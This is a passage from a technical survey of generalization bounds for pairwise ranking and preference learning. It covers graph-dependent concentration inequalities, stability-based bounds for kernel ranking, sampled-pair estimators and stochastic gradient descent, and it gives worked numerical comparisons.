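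This approach has the same limitation as regrouping, since its bound is nearly what a single independent set would give. Ralaivola and colleagues leave open whether the Hoeffding decomposition could tighten the bound.

### Functions that do not split

The covering argument works only for functions that split into a weighted sum over independent sets. The generalization gap of a trained model does not split this way, because changing one training pair changes the model and therefore its loss on all the other pairs. *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (2019) introduced inequalities for functions that do not split, and Zhang and Amini survey them.

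Let $c_k$ be the most that replacing comparison $k$ alone can change the function. If the dependency graph consists of one or more trees (connected graphs without cycles), the sum $\sum_kc_k^2$ in McDiarmid's inequality becomes

$$\sum_{\text{trees}}\min_kc_k^2+\sum_{\text{edges }\{k,l\}}(c_k+c_l)^2.$$

For $N$ comparisons in a single chain (AB, BC, CD and so on) with every $c_k=1/N$, this quantity is $(4N-3)/N^2$, so the effective number of comparisons in the bound is about $N/4$. That is half of what Janson's inequality gives for an average.

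Other graphs need an extra step, which merges vertices into groups until the groups form a tree or several trees. The merged groups then count as single vertices with larger $c_k$. The smallest sum that any grouping can achieve with every $c_k=1$ is the forest complexity $\Lambda$, and the effective number is $N^2/\Lambda$. In the ring of six comparisons, groups of sizes 1, 2, 2 and 1 form a chain with

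$$\Lambda\le3^2+4^2+3^2+1=35,$$

and the effective number is $36/35$, or about 1, compared with 3 for an average.

When the comparisons come from known independent items, we can instead apply McDiarmid's inequality to the items, as for all pairs. If the items determine the labels, replacing an item that appears in $d_i$ comparisons changes the function by at most $d_i/N$, so the effective number is $N^2/\sum_i d_i^2$. For the ring this is $36/24=1.5$. The forest complexity is therefore most useful for dependent data that do not come from independent items.

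## Bounds from the stability of the learning algorithm

To apply McDiarmid's inequality to a trained model's generalization gap, we need to know how much replacing one item can change the gap. The bounds so far avoid this problem by controlling every function in the class at once, which makes them looser for richer classes. We can instead study only the function that training returns and measure how much it changes when one item is replaced. Bousquet and Elisseeff developed this approach for classification and regression in 2002, and Agarwal and Niyogi extended it to ranking.

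### Loss stability and score stability

Let $\hat s^{(i)}$ be the function that an algorithm learns instead of $\hat s$ when some other item replaces item $i$. The algorithm has uniform loss stability $\beta$ if, for every training set, every replacement and every pair of items $z,z'$,

$$|\ell(\hat s;z,z')-\ell(\hat s^{(i)};z,z')|\le\beta.$$

A learning algorithm has uniform score stability $\nu$ if $|\hat s(x)-\hat s^{(i)}(x)|\le\nu$ for every $x$ and $i$, where $\hat s$ is the scoring function learned from $n$ training items and $\hat s^{(i)}$ is the one learned after replacing item $i$. This is useful if $\nu$ shrinks as $n$ grows. For example, suppose each item has one feature and a label, both in $[0,1]$, and the algorithm scores an item by multiplying its feature by the average training label. Replacing one training item changes that average by at most $1/n$, so $\nu=1/n$.

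These conditions are strict because they must hold for every training set and every replacement. Weaker versions need to hold only on average or with high probability, but then the guarantee depends on the data distribution.

### From stability to a generalization bound

Take an algorithm whose output does not depend on the order of the items, and a loss between 0 and $M$. Theorem 6 of Agarwal and Niyogi states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

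$$R(\hat s)<\hat R(\hat s)+2\beta+(n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the gap $R(\hat s)-\hat R(\hat s)$ as a function of the $n$ independent items. Replacing item $i$ moves the population risk by at most $\beta$, because it moves the loss on every pair by at most $\beta$. The empirical risk contains two kinds of pairs. On the pairs without item $i$, only the model has changed, so each loss moves by at most $\beta$. On the $n-1$ pairs with item $i$, the data have changed too, and the loss can move by as much as $M$. But those pairs are only a fraction $2/n$ of the total, so the gap moves by at most

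$$\beta+\beta+\frac{2M}{n}=2\Big(\beta+\frac Mn\Big).$$

Inserting this into McDiarmid's inequality gives the last term of the theorem. To bound the expected gap, we replace two training items $i$ and $j$ with fresh ones and retrain. By symmetry, the original model's expected loss on the pair $(i,j)$ equals the retrained model's expected loss on the fresh pair. The original model's expected loss on the fresh pair is $R(\hat s)$. The two training sets differ by two replacements, so the expected gap is at most $2\beta$.

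The dependence between pairs adds little difficulty to this proof, because one item directly affects only a fraction $2/n$ of the training losses in ranking, compared with $1/n$ in classification. For a function fixed in advance, $\beta=0$ and the theorem gives the McDiarmid margin from the first section, which is 0.077 for 1,000 items. For a learned function, the theorem multiplies that margin by $1+n\beta/M$ and adds $2\beta$. The bound therefore shrinks with more data only if $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

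### Why the 0-1 loss is never stable

If replacing one training item can change how an algorithm orders two items $x$ and $x'$, it can change the 0-1 loss on that pair by 1 when their labels differ, however small the change in the scores. So $\beta=1$ at every sample size, unless the algorithm returns the same order whatever the data.

Agarwal and Niyogi get round this with a loss that changes gradually. Let $t$ again be the margin, and choose a scale $\gamma>0$. Their loss is

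$$\ell_\gamma=\min\Big\{|y-y'|,\ \max\Big(0,\ |y-y'|-\frac t\gamma\Big)\Big\}.$$

With labels 3 and 1 and $\gamma=1$, the loss is 2 for any wrong order, 0.5 at a margin of 1.5, and 0 at margins of 2 or more. It is at least the 0-1 loss weighted by $|y-y'|$, so a bound on its population risk also bounds the weighted misordering risk. If no score changes by more than $\nu$, no margin changes by more than $2\nu$, so $\ell_\gamma$ has loss stability $2\nu/\gamma$. Theorem 6 then holds with the weighted misordering risk on the left and the average of $\ell_\gamma$ over the training pairs on the right. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the stability terms but increases the training loss.

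### Kernel ranking

A kernel method scores an item by $s(x)=\langle w,\Phi(x)\rangle$, where $\Phi$ maps the features to a vector that may have infinitely many coordinates. Linear scores are the special case $\Phi(x)=x$. The kernel function computes inner products between the mapped vectors without constructing them. Let $\|s\|$ be the length of $w$, and suppose every $\Phi(x)$ has length at most $\kappa$, so $|s(x)|\le\kappa\|s\|$.

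Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs plus a penalty:

$$F(s)=\hat R_\ell(s)+\lambda\|s\|^2.$$

In this section, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ measures how steep the loss is. The loss must be convex in the scores and change by at most $\sigma(|\Delta(x)|+|\Delta(x')|)$ when the two scores change by $\Delta(x)$ and $\Delta(x')$. The hinge and Bradley-Terry losses satisfy this with $\sigma=1$.

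To see how far the minimizer can move, let $F^{(i)}$ be the objective after the replacement and put $\Delta=\hat s^{(i)}-\hat s$. The penalty makes $F$ rise at least as fast as $\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$ away from its minimum, and $\hat s^{(i)}$ minimizes $F^{(i)}$, so

$$\lambda\|\Delta\|^2\le F(\hat s^{(i)})-F(\hat s)\le\big[F-F^{(i)}\big](\hat s^{(i)})-\big[F-F^{(i)}\big](\hat s).$$

The objectives $F$ and $F^{(i)}$ differ only in the $n-1$ pairs with the old item and the $n-1$ pairs with the new one. Each of these has weight $2/(n(n-1))$, and its loss differs between $\hat s$ and $\hat s^{(i)}$ by at most $2\sigma\kappa\|\Delta\|$. Hence

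$$\lambda\|\Delta\|^2\le\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\cdot2(n-1)\cdot2\sigma\kappa\|\Delta\|=\frac{8\sigma\kappa}{n}\|\Delta\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\nu=\kappa\|\Delta\|\le\frac{8\sigma\kappa^2}{\lambda n}.$$

This is Theorem 11 of Agarwal and Niyogi, who get the same constant by a slightly different argument. The 8 could be reduced to 4, since $F^{(i)}$ also grows at least as fast as $\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$ away from its own minimum.

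With $\gamma=1$ and labels in $[0,M]$, their Corollary 12 follows:

$$R(\hat s)<\hat R_{\ell_1}(\hat s)+\frac{32\sigma\kappa^2}{\lambda n}+\Big(\frac{16\sigma\kappa^2}{\lambda}+M\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of features, and it covers kernels such as the Gaussian, whose function class has infinite VC dimension. It is informative only when the penalty $\lambda$ is well above $1/\sqrt n$.

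With $\sigma=\kappa=M=1$, 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the bound adds $0.0032+17\times0.0245\approx0.42$ to the training loss at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.1$, it adds $0.032+161\times0.0245\approx3.97$, which is more than the maximum possible risk of 1.

Even an added term of 0.42 is too large, because a function that gives every item the same score has risk at most 0.25 without any training. Its loss on a pair is half the difference between the two labels, and two random labels in $[0,1]$ differ by at most 0.5 on average. At $\lambda=1$, the added term falls below 0.25 only at about 28,000 items and reaches 0.05 at about 700,000. Using the 4 instead of the 8 would reduce the two added terms at 10,000 items to 0.22 and 2.0.

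The bound is looser for squared loss because the slope of that loss grows with the scores. Earlier stability bounds by Cortes and co-workers assumed that every function in the class stays within a fixed distance of the truth, which no kernel class satisfies. Agarwal and Niyogi instead use the fact that the zero function has a loss of at most $M^2$, so the minimizer has $\|\hat s\|\le M/\sqrt\lambda$. For functions within this norm bound, the squared loss has $\sigma=2M+4\kappa M/\sqrt\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ this gives $\sigma=6$, and the bound adds 2.4 for 10,000 items.

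### Missing comparisons and noisy judges

Agarwal and Niyogi also treat the case where labellers judge only a random subset of the pairs. For $N=n^s$ comparisons among $n$ items, with $1<s<2$, their bound contains a confidence term that depends on $n^{s-1}=N/n$. They conclude that the effective sample size in ranking is proportional to the number of pairs divided by the number of items. For 10,000 items and a million comparisons, that ratio is 100, and the confidence term is 0.137 even for a function fixed in advance.

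This bound is too pessimistic because its proof replaces the sum of the squared numbers of comparisons per item with its value in the most uneven design possible. If each item appears in 200 comparisons, applying McDiarmid's inequality to the actual counts gives 0.027. Selecting the comparisons at random comes very close to this equal design.

Uneven designs harm stability as well. If item $i$ appears in $d_i$ of the $N$ comparisons, the argument for kernel ranking gives

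$$\|\Delta\|\le\frac{4\sigma\kappa d_i}{\lambda N}.$$

An item that appears in every comparison can therefore change the model by an amount that does not shrink with more data. In a balanced design, each item appears in $d_i=2N/n$ pairs, and the bound is the same as for training on all pairs.

In all these results, the items determine the outcomes of their comparisons. In 2009, Agarwal and Niyogi listed the case where each comparison has new noise as an open problem and knew of no generalization bound for it.

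For kernel ranking, the McDiarmid argument extends if the judges' noise is independent across comparisons given the items, because we can then add one independent noise variable for each comparison. Changing a noise variable alters one loss out of $n(n-1)/2$, whereas replacing an item alters $n-1$ of them, so a noise variable can move the gap only $1/(n-1)$ times as far. There are many more noise variables than items, but together they multiply the sum of squared changes by only $1+1/(2(n-1))$, an increase of 0.005% for 10,000 items. A judge with the same bias in many comparisons would break the independence assumption.

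### Replacing $\sqrt n$ with $\log n$

The dominant term in Theorem 6 is of order $\sqrt n\,\beta$, because McDiarmid's inequality allows each item to move the gap by $\beta$ in an unfavourable direction. Lei, Ledent and Kloft (2020), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Pairwise Learning*, reduce it to order $\beta\log n$. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R(\hat s)-\hat R(\hat s)|\le4\beta+48\sqrt6\,e\,\beta\lceil\log_2(n-1)\rceil\ln\frac e\delta+12\sqrt2\,e\,M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

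where $M$ now bounds only the loss on each pair averaged over training sets.

The proof, in the supplement to *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Pairwise Learning*, compares $\hat s$ with the function $\hat s^{(ij)}$ learned after fresh items replace both $i$ and $j$. The pair $(Z_i,Z_j)$ is new data for $\hat s^{(ij)}$. Since two replacements move any loss by at most $2\beta$,

$$|R(\hat s)-\hat R(\hat s)|\le4\beta+\Big|\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}g_{ij}\Big|,\qquad g_{ij}=\mathbb E'\big[R(\hat s^{(ij)})-\ell(\hat s^{(ij)};Z_i,Z_j)\big],$$

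where $\mathbb E'$ averages over the fresh items. The $n(n-1)$ terms $g_{ij}$ share items. Lei and colleagues split each one into a part that averages to zero over $Z_j$ and a part that averages to zero over $Z_i$. With one item fixed, each part becomes a sum of $n-1$ functions, one for each remaining item.

Two of these functions, $g_j$ and $g_k$, are nearly uncorrelated. The function $g_j$ averages to zero over $Z_j$, and $g_k$ depends on $Z_j$ only because item $j$ helped train the model, which limits the effect to $2\beta$. The same holds with $j$ and $k$ exchanged, so their covariance is at most $\beta^2$. For losses in $[0,1]$, the average of the $n-1$ functions has a variance of at most

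$$\frac{1}{4(n-1)}+\beta^2.$$

The typical size of the sum is therefore of order $1/\sqrt n+\beta$, without the factor $\sqrt n$. A concentration inequality by Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy turns this into a bound that holds at every confidence level, with an additional factor $\log n$.

The improvement matters most when the penalty is small. The excess risk of $\hat s$ over the best function $s^\circ$ in the class is at most the generalization gap plus $\lambda\|s^\circ\|^2$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. With Theorem 6, the gap is of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt n)$. The bound is smallest at $\lambda\approx n^{-1/4}$, which gives an excess risk of order $n^{-1/4}$. With the sharper theorem, the gap is of order $\log n/(\lambda n)+1/\sqrt n$, so taking $\lambda\approx n^{-1/2}$ gives an excess risk of order $n^{-1/2}\log n$. Ignoring the logarithm, a tenfold reduction in excess risk requires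 100 times as many items, compared with 10,000 times as many at the older rate. No method can achieve a faster rate than $n^{-1/2}$ for all convex pairwise losses, because a pairwise loss may depend only on its first item, which makes the task ordinary learning from $n$ examples.

Lei and colleagues also drop the assumption that the loss is bounded. The hinge loss has no upper limit, and the penalty alone guarantees only that $\|\hat s\|$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt\lambda$. They apply Theorem 1 to the difference between the loss of $\hat s$ and that of $s_\lambda$, the minimizer of the penalized population risk. Stability implies that these two functions are close, with

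$$\mathbb E\|\hat s-s_\lambda\|^2\le\frac{4\beta}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, 10,000 items and $\sigma=\kappa=1$, the root-mean-square distance is at most 0.8, while the norm of $\hat s$ could be as large as 3.2. The loss of $s_\lambda$ needs only a bounded variance, because $s_\lambda$ does not depend on the sample and Hoeffding's inequality for small variances applies.

### The constants

The better rate comes with large constants. For kernel ranking at $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 items, the loss stability is $\beta=16/(\lambda n)=0.0016$. At 95% confidence with $M=1$, the stability terms of the sharper theorem are

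$$4\times0.0016+48\sqrt6\times e\times0.0016\times14\times3.996\approx28.6,$$

and the last term is 0.92. The older bound gives 0.42 in total. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stability-based Generalization Analysis for Mixtures of Pointwise and Pairwise Learning*, restate the theorem with $48\sqrt2$ in place of $48\sqrt6$, which still gives a stability term of 16.5.

The stability terms of the two theorems are equal at about $2.1\times10^8$ items, whatever the value of $\beta$, or at about $6\times10^7$ with the smaller constant. Having more items than that is not enough to make the sharper theorem useful. If $\lambda$ stays at 1, the last term of its bound is about $92/\sqrt n$, while the whole older bound is about $42/\sqrt n$, so the sharper theorem gives a larger bound for every $n$. If $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$, the two bounds are equal near $2.1\times10^8$ items, but both are about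 39 there. The sharper theorem's bound falls below 0.5 only at about three trillion items.

Most of this looseness comes from demanding a bound that holds at every confidence level. The variance bound above and Chebyshev's inequality give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for losses in $[0,1]$,

$$|R(\hat s)-\hat R(\hat s)|\le4\beta+\frac{2}{\sqrt\delta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{4(n-1)}+\beta^2}.$$

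This bound gives 0.053 in the first example, but its factor $1/\sqrt\delta$ makes it weak when the failure probability $\delta$ is small. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it gives 10.5, while Theorem 6 gives 0.90.

Regrouping offers another comparison. Agarwal and Niyogi argue that uniform bounds cannot cover classes such as that of the Gaussian kernel, but the penalty restricts the learned function to a ball with $\|s\|\le\sqrt{M/\lambda}$, and the Rademacher complexity of that ball does not depend on the number of features. For $\sigma=1$ and the hinge loss, the argument from the section on regrouping gives a margin of

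$$4\kappa\sqrt{\frac{M}{\lambda\lfloor n/2\rfloor}}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\lfloor n/2\rfloor}}.$$

The table shows what each argument adds to the training loss at 95% confidence, with $\sigma=\kappa=M=1$. In the last two rows $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$.

| Items | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Theorem 6 (Agarwal and Niyogi) | Theorem 1 (Lei and colleagues) | Variance and Chebyshev | Regrouping within the ball |
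|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.42 | 29.5 | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 4.0 | 287 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 39 | 409 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 39 | 55 | 0.021 | 0.057 |

The two published stability theorems give the largest bounds in every row. The Chebyshev version matches the regrouping bound at the smallest $n$ and is tighter for larger $n$, because with $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$ it shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, while regrouping within the ball shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$.

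The later paper *Generalization Guarantee of SGD for Pairwise Learning* (Lei, Liu and Ying, 2021) refines only the sampling term. It compares the gap of $\hat s$ with that of the best model and replaces the constant $M$ in the last term with the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' losses. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the term falls from 0.92 to about 0.004 for 10,000 items. The constant on the stability term is about 377, so the total stays far above 1.

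### Replacing two items on average

For the expected gap alone, a much weaker notion of stability is enough. Lei, Ledent and Kloft call an algorithm on-average stable with parameter $\beta$ if

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb E\big[\ell(\hat s^{(ij)};Z_i,Z_j)-\ell(\hat s;Z_i,Z_j)\big]\le\beta.$$

Each term measures how much the model's loss on a pair increases when neither of its items was in the training set. The left-hand side equals the expected generalization gap because $(Z_i,Z_j)$ is a fresh pair for $\hat s^{(ij)}$. The definition averages over training sets and pairs, so a single unusual dataset or pair has little effect on the average.

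This pays off for smooth losses, whose gradient is small wherever the loss is small. A pair that the model already orders with a wide margin exerts almost no pull on the model, so removing its items changes little. For a kernel or linear model with the Bradley-Terry loss, $\kappa=1$ and $\lambda n\ge4$, their Theorem 6 becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat s)-\hat R(\hat s)\big]\le\Big(\frac{32}{\lambda n}+\frac{256}{(\lambda n)^2}\Big)\,\mathbb E\,\hat R(\hat s).$$

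With 10,000 items, $\lambda=0.01$ and an average training loss of 0.1, the expected gap is at most 0.035. Uniform stability gives $2\beta=0.32$.

For a suitable $\lambda$, the expected excess risk over the best function $s^\circ$ in the class is then of order

$$\|s^\circ\|\sqrt{\frac{R(s^\circ)}{n}}+\frac{\|s^\circ\|^2}{n}.$$

If some function of moderate norm has almost no loss, the first term vanishes and the rate is $1/n$. Human preferences are usually too noisy for this. If judges choose the better of two responses 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss cannot fall below 0.33, and the first term, which shrinks more slowly, dominates.

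*Stability-based Generalization Analysis of Randomized Coordinate Descent for Pairwise Learning* (2025) applies the on-average approach to another training method, randomized coordinate descent, which updates one randomly chosen parameter at a time. When the objective is smooth and at least as curved as $\lambda\|s\|^2$, about $n$ updates give an expected excess risk of order $1/(\lambda n)$.

### Neural networks

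The stability of kernel ranking comes from the penalty, which gives a convex objective a single minimum. When a neural network computes the scores, the objective can have many separate minima even with the penalty. Replacing one item can then change which minimum is lowest and move the minimizer to distant weights that give quite different scores.

The kernel bounds still apply to a neural network if its features are fixed and training fits only a final linear layer, because the model is then linear in its parameters. Here $\kappa$ is the largest norm of a feature vector. The features must come from data other than the training comparisons, since otherwise replacing an item would also change the features.

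Lei, Liu and Ying note that stability generally requires convexity. For non-convex losses they instead bound the gradient of the risk over all parameter values at once, much as Li and Liu do. They obtain a stability bound for these losses only under a Polyak-Łojasiewicz-type condition.

Work on preference learning often assumes a particular stability rate. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls $\beta$ of order $1/n$ unrealistic for deep preference models trained with stochastic gradient descent and takes $n^{-1/2}$ as the best rate one can argue for in general. At that rate, the main term of Theorem 6 stays constant as $n$ grows, so the paper uses a bound of the $\beta\log n$ type. This bound shrinks, but with the constants of Lei, Ledent and Kloft and $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, it exceeds 1 until there are about 1.6 billion items.

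*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) applies uniform stability to a later stage, in which the language model trains against a reward model with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Whichever model we study, the independent unit in grouped data is a prompt with all its responses, so we would have to replace that whole unit to measure stability.

Without convexity, the remaining way to limit how far the model moves is to take few or small training steps. Lei, Ledent and Kloft point out that the steps must then be so small that the training loss falls very slowly.

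## Training on sampled pairs and with stochastic gradients

Training on all pairs soon becomes impractical as the number of items grows. Ten thousand items form about 50 million pairs and a million items form about 500 billion, and a learner that minimizes the average loss over all pairs must compute the loss on every pair at each training step. In practice, learners use a sample of the pairs, either chosen before training or redrawn at every step. Sampling about as many pairs as there are items usually loses little precision, because the number of items already limits the precision of the average over all pairs.

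### The variance of an average over sampled pairs

An incomplete U-statistic is the average of the pair function over $B$ pairs, instead of all $n(n-1)/2$. Suppose we draw the $B$ pairs uniformly with replacement and call their average $\tilde U_B$. Given the items, the draws are independent with mean $U_n$, and the variance of each draw is the spread of the pair function over all pairs in the sample:

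$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}h(Z_i,Z_j)^2-U_n^2.$$

The first term has expectation $\zeta_2+\theta^2$ and the second has expectation $\operatorname{Var}(U_n)+\theta^2$, where $\zeta_2$ is again the variance of the loss on one pair. The expected spread is therefore $\zeta_2-\operatorname{Var}(U_n)$. Sampling divides it by $B$ and adds it to the variance of $U_n$ itself:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde U_B)=\Big(1-\frac1B\Big)\operatorname{Var}(U_n)+\frac{\zeta_2}{B}.$$

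Take 1,000 items, $\zeta_2=0.25$ and an item-effect variance of $\zeta_1=0.05$.

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.00045 | 0.0212 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.000225 | 0.0150 |
| 499,500 (each once) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0142 |

With 2% of the pairs, the standard deviation is only 6% larger than with all of them. The variance over all pairs is about $4\zeta_1/n$, so the number of sampled pairs needed to keep the extra variance below a given percentage of that grows in proportion to $n$. In this example, 12,500 pairs keep the extra variance at 10%. If the item effects are zero, the variance over all pairs is of order $1/n^2$, and matching it takes on the order of $n^2$ sampled pairs.

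A learner can do better than random draws at no extra cost. If every item appears in the same number of the $B$ pairs and no pair repeats, the variance is about

$$\frac{4\zeta_1}{n}+\frac{\zeta_2-2\zeta_1}{B},$$

because a balanced design removes the noise from drawing some items more often than others. With 1,000 pairs, this gives 0.00035 instead of 0.00045.

The same reasoning covers a learned function. Given the items, the $B$ draws are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the difference between the sampled and the full empirical risk, with $B$ as the sample size. A class of VC dimension $V$ produces at most $(eN/V)^V$ patterns of 0-1 losses on the $N=n(n-1)/2$ pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draws, the two risks therefore differ, for every function in the class, by at most

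$$\sqrt{\frac{V\ln(eN/V)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2B}}.$$

For $V=10$, 100,000 items and 100,000 sampled pairs, this is 0.033 at 95% confidence, and it adds at most twice that, 0.065, to the excess risk. The bound for training on all five billion pairs was already 0.27. In *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, Clémençon, Colin and Bellet showed that, in general, sampling on the order of $n$ pairs preserves the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

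### Choosing which pairs to sample

Uniform sampling ignores anything the learner knows about the pairs in advance. Davy and colleagues borrow from survey sampling, where statisticians deliberately sample some people more often than others and then correct for it. Each pair gets an inclusion probability $p_{ij}$, and the estimate divides each sampled loss by its probability:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{sampled}}\frac{\ell(s;Z_i,Z_j)}{p_{ij}}.$$

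This Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased as long as every pair has a nonzero probability of being sampled. The simplest design includes or excludes each pair independently. Davy and colleagues prove that, for a given expected number of sampled pairs, the best probabilities are proportional to each pair's root-mean-square loss conditional on easily obtained information about its two items.

Suppose that 10% of pairs are recognizably hard, with a misordering rate of 50%, and that the rate on the others is 5%. The best design samples a hard pair about 3.2 times as often as an easy one. This reduces the sampling variance by 22%, from $0.095/B$ to $0.074/B$. Much larger gains require a few pairs to account for most of the total loss and a proxy that can identify them.

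The second result of Davy and colleagues is that sampling items and using every pair among them gives a higher variance than sampling the same number of pairs directly. In the example with 1,000 items, 45 sampled items give 990 pairs and a variance of about 0.0046, ten times that of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. No choice of item probabilities removes this disadvantage, because the chance of including a pair is the product of its two item probabilities and so cannot be raised for one hard pair alone.

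They measured both effects with $B=n$ sampled pairs. Each ratio in the table is the variance of the worse method divided by that of the better one.

| Data | Items | Correlation of proxy and loss | Uniform vs informed, random sample size | Uniform vs informed, fixed sample size | Sampling items vs sampling pairs |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic, few pairs carry the loss | | 0.97 | 64 | 105 | 9 |
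| MovieLens (film ratings) | 1,683 | 0.51 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 42 |
| Cora (citation network) | 2,708 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 40 |
| LFW (face photographs) | 13,233 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 77 |

On the real datasets, sampling pairs instead of items mattered far more than using proxies to choose the pairs. The proxies were easily obtained quantities, such as a film's popularity or visual attributes of a face.

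By their Corollary 1, training on $B=cn$ sampled pairs gives an excess risk of order $(C_1/\sqrt c+C_2)/\sqrt n$. But the constants depend on the smallest inclusion probability, which shrinks like $1/n$ when $B=cn$. The rate still holds up to a logarithmic factor if no pair's probability is far below the average, because in the underlying Theorem 2 the smallest probability can be moved inside a logarithm.

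The theorem does not, however, support the claim that a good proxy tightens the guarantee. If $a_{ij}$ is the proxy to which the probabilities are proportional, the main term is a constant times

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{mean}(a)\cdot\operatorname{mean}(1/a)}{B}},$$

up to the logarithm of the size of the class. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of the two means is smallest when all the $a_{ij}$ are equal, so uniform sampling gives the best bound. If half the pairs have $a=1$ and the other half $a=3$, the bound is 15% larger than for uniform sampling. The proof replaces every loss with its maximum $M$, which discards the relation between the proxy and the loss. Davy and colleagues list bounds that account for the variance reduction as future work.

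Their training experiments support correcting for unequal sampling probabilities. With 2,000 pairs per epoch on Cora and LFW, uniform and informed sampling both approached the loss of training on all pairs. A method that picks hard pairs without reweighting them levelled off at a higher loss because it minimizes a different average. On LFW, informed sampling matched the false-acceptance rate of full training after about 900,000 pairs, compared with about 80 million for full training.

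### Stochastic gradient descent on random pairs

Stochastic gradient descent redraws its sample at every step. In the simplest version, step $t$ draws one pair uniformly from all pairs and moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\nabla\ell(w_t;Z_{i_t},Z_{j_t}),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size in this section. The number of steps $T$ is also the number of gradients that the learner computes.

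Stability analysis compares two runs of the algorithm that use the same random draws but training sets differing in one item. A step uses different data in the two runs only if its pair contains the replaced item. That item belongs to $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the probability is $2/n$, compared with $1/n$ when a step draws a single item.

Assume that the loss is convex in $w$, that its gradient has length at most $L$, and that it is smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $H$ times the change in $w$. For two parameter vectors $w$ and $w'$ and the same pair, write $g$ for the difference between their gradients. Convexity and smoothness give $\langle w-w',g\rangle\ge\|g\|^2/H$, and therefore

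$$\|w-w'-\eta g\|^2\le\|w-w'\|^2-\eta\Big(\frac2H-\eta\Big)\|g\|^2.$$

If $\eta\le2/H$, a step on a shared pair never moves the two runs further apart. A step on a pair with the replaced item can add at most $2L\eta_t$ to their distance. The expected distance after $T$ steps is thus at most $\frac2n\sum_t2L\eta_t$, and multiplying by $L$ turns it into a bound on the change in the loss:

$$\beta\le\frac{4L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

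This $\beta$ is an average over the random draws, which is enough to bound the expected generalization gap by $2\beta$, whereas uniform stability holds for every run. If the learner instead draws from a fixed list of $N$ comparisons, the probability $2/n$ becomes $d_i/N$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons that contain item $i$. Uneven designs therefore harm stability, as they do in kernel ranking.

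Shen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Stability and Optimization Error of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Pairwise Learning*, obtained the same formula for an algorithm that pairs each drawn item with all items drawn earlier. The new item is the replaced one with probability $1/n$. Otherwise, the replaced item makes up on average $1/n$ of the earlier items. Each case adds $2L\eta_t/n$ to the expected distance.

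More steps make the training loss smaller and the model less stable. For a constant step size and the average of all iterates, the standard optimization bound for convex losses is $\|w^\circ\|^2/(2\eta T)+\eta L^2/2$, where $w^\circ$ is the best parameter vector and training starts at zero. Averaging also halves the stability bound. Adding the two parts and choosing the best $\eta$ gives an expected excess risk of at most

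$$L\|w^\circ\|\sqrt{\frac8n+\frac1T}.$$

For the Bradley-Terry loss with linear scores and feature vectors of length at most 1, $L$ is 2. With $\|w^\circ\|=1$ and $n=10{,}000$ items, the bound is 0.085 after 1,000 steps, 0.060 after 10,000 and 0.057 after 100,000. The bound hardly improves after about $n$ steps, even though the learner has seen at most 0.02% of the pairs by then.

Because the hinge loss is not smooth, a gradient step can move the two runs apart even when both use the same pair. The known bounds then need on the order of $n^2$ steps, with a much smaller step size, to reach the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. For 10,000 items, that is about 100 million gradients, twice the number of pairs.

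Without convexity the problem is worse, since a step can multiply the distance by $1+\eta H$. With $H=1$ and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the factor could reach $e^{100}$. Step sizes that shrink like $1/t$ reduce the exponential growth to a power of $T$. Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Stochastic and Online Gradient Descent Algorithms for Pairwise Learning*, prove an excess risk of order

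$$n^{-\frac{2H+\mu}{4H+\mu}},$$

where $\mu$ is the constant in the condition. For $H=10\mu$ the rate is $n^{-0.51}$, and the learner must stop after about $\sqrt n$ steps, up to constants.

### A bound that holds with high probability

A bound on the expected gap allows an occasional run to do much worse. In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Pairwise Learning*, Lei and colleagues treat the sequence of drawn pairs as fixed, which makes the algorithm deterministic, and apply their stability theorem. Their Theorem 4 covers convex, smooth losses with bounded gradients and a constant step size of order $1/\sqrt T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalization gap of the last iterate is of order

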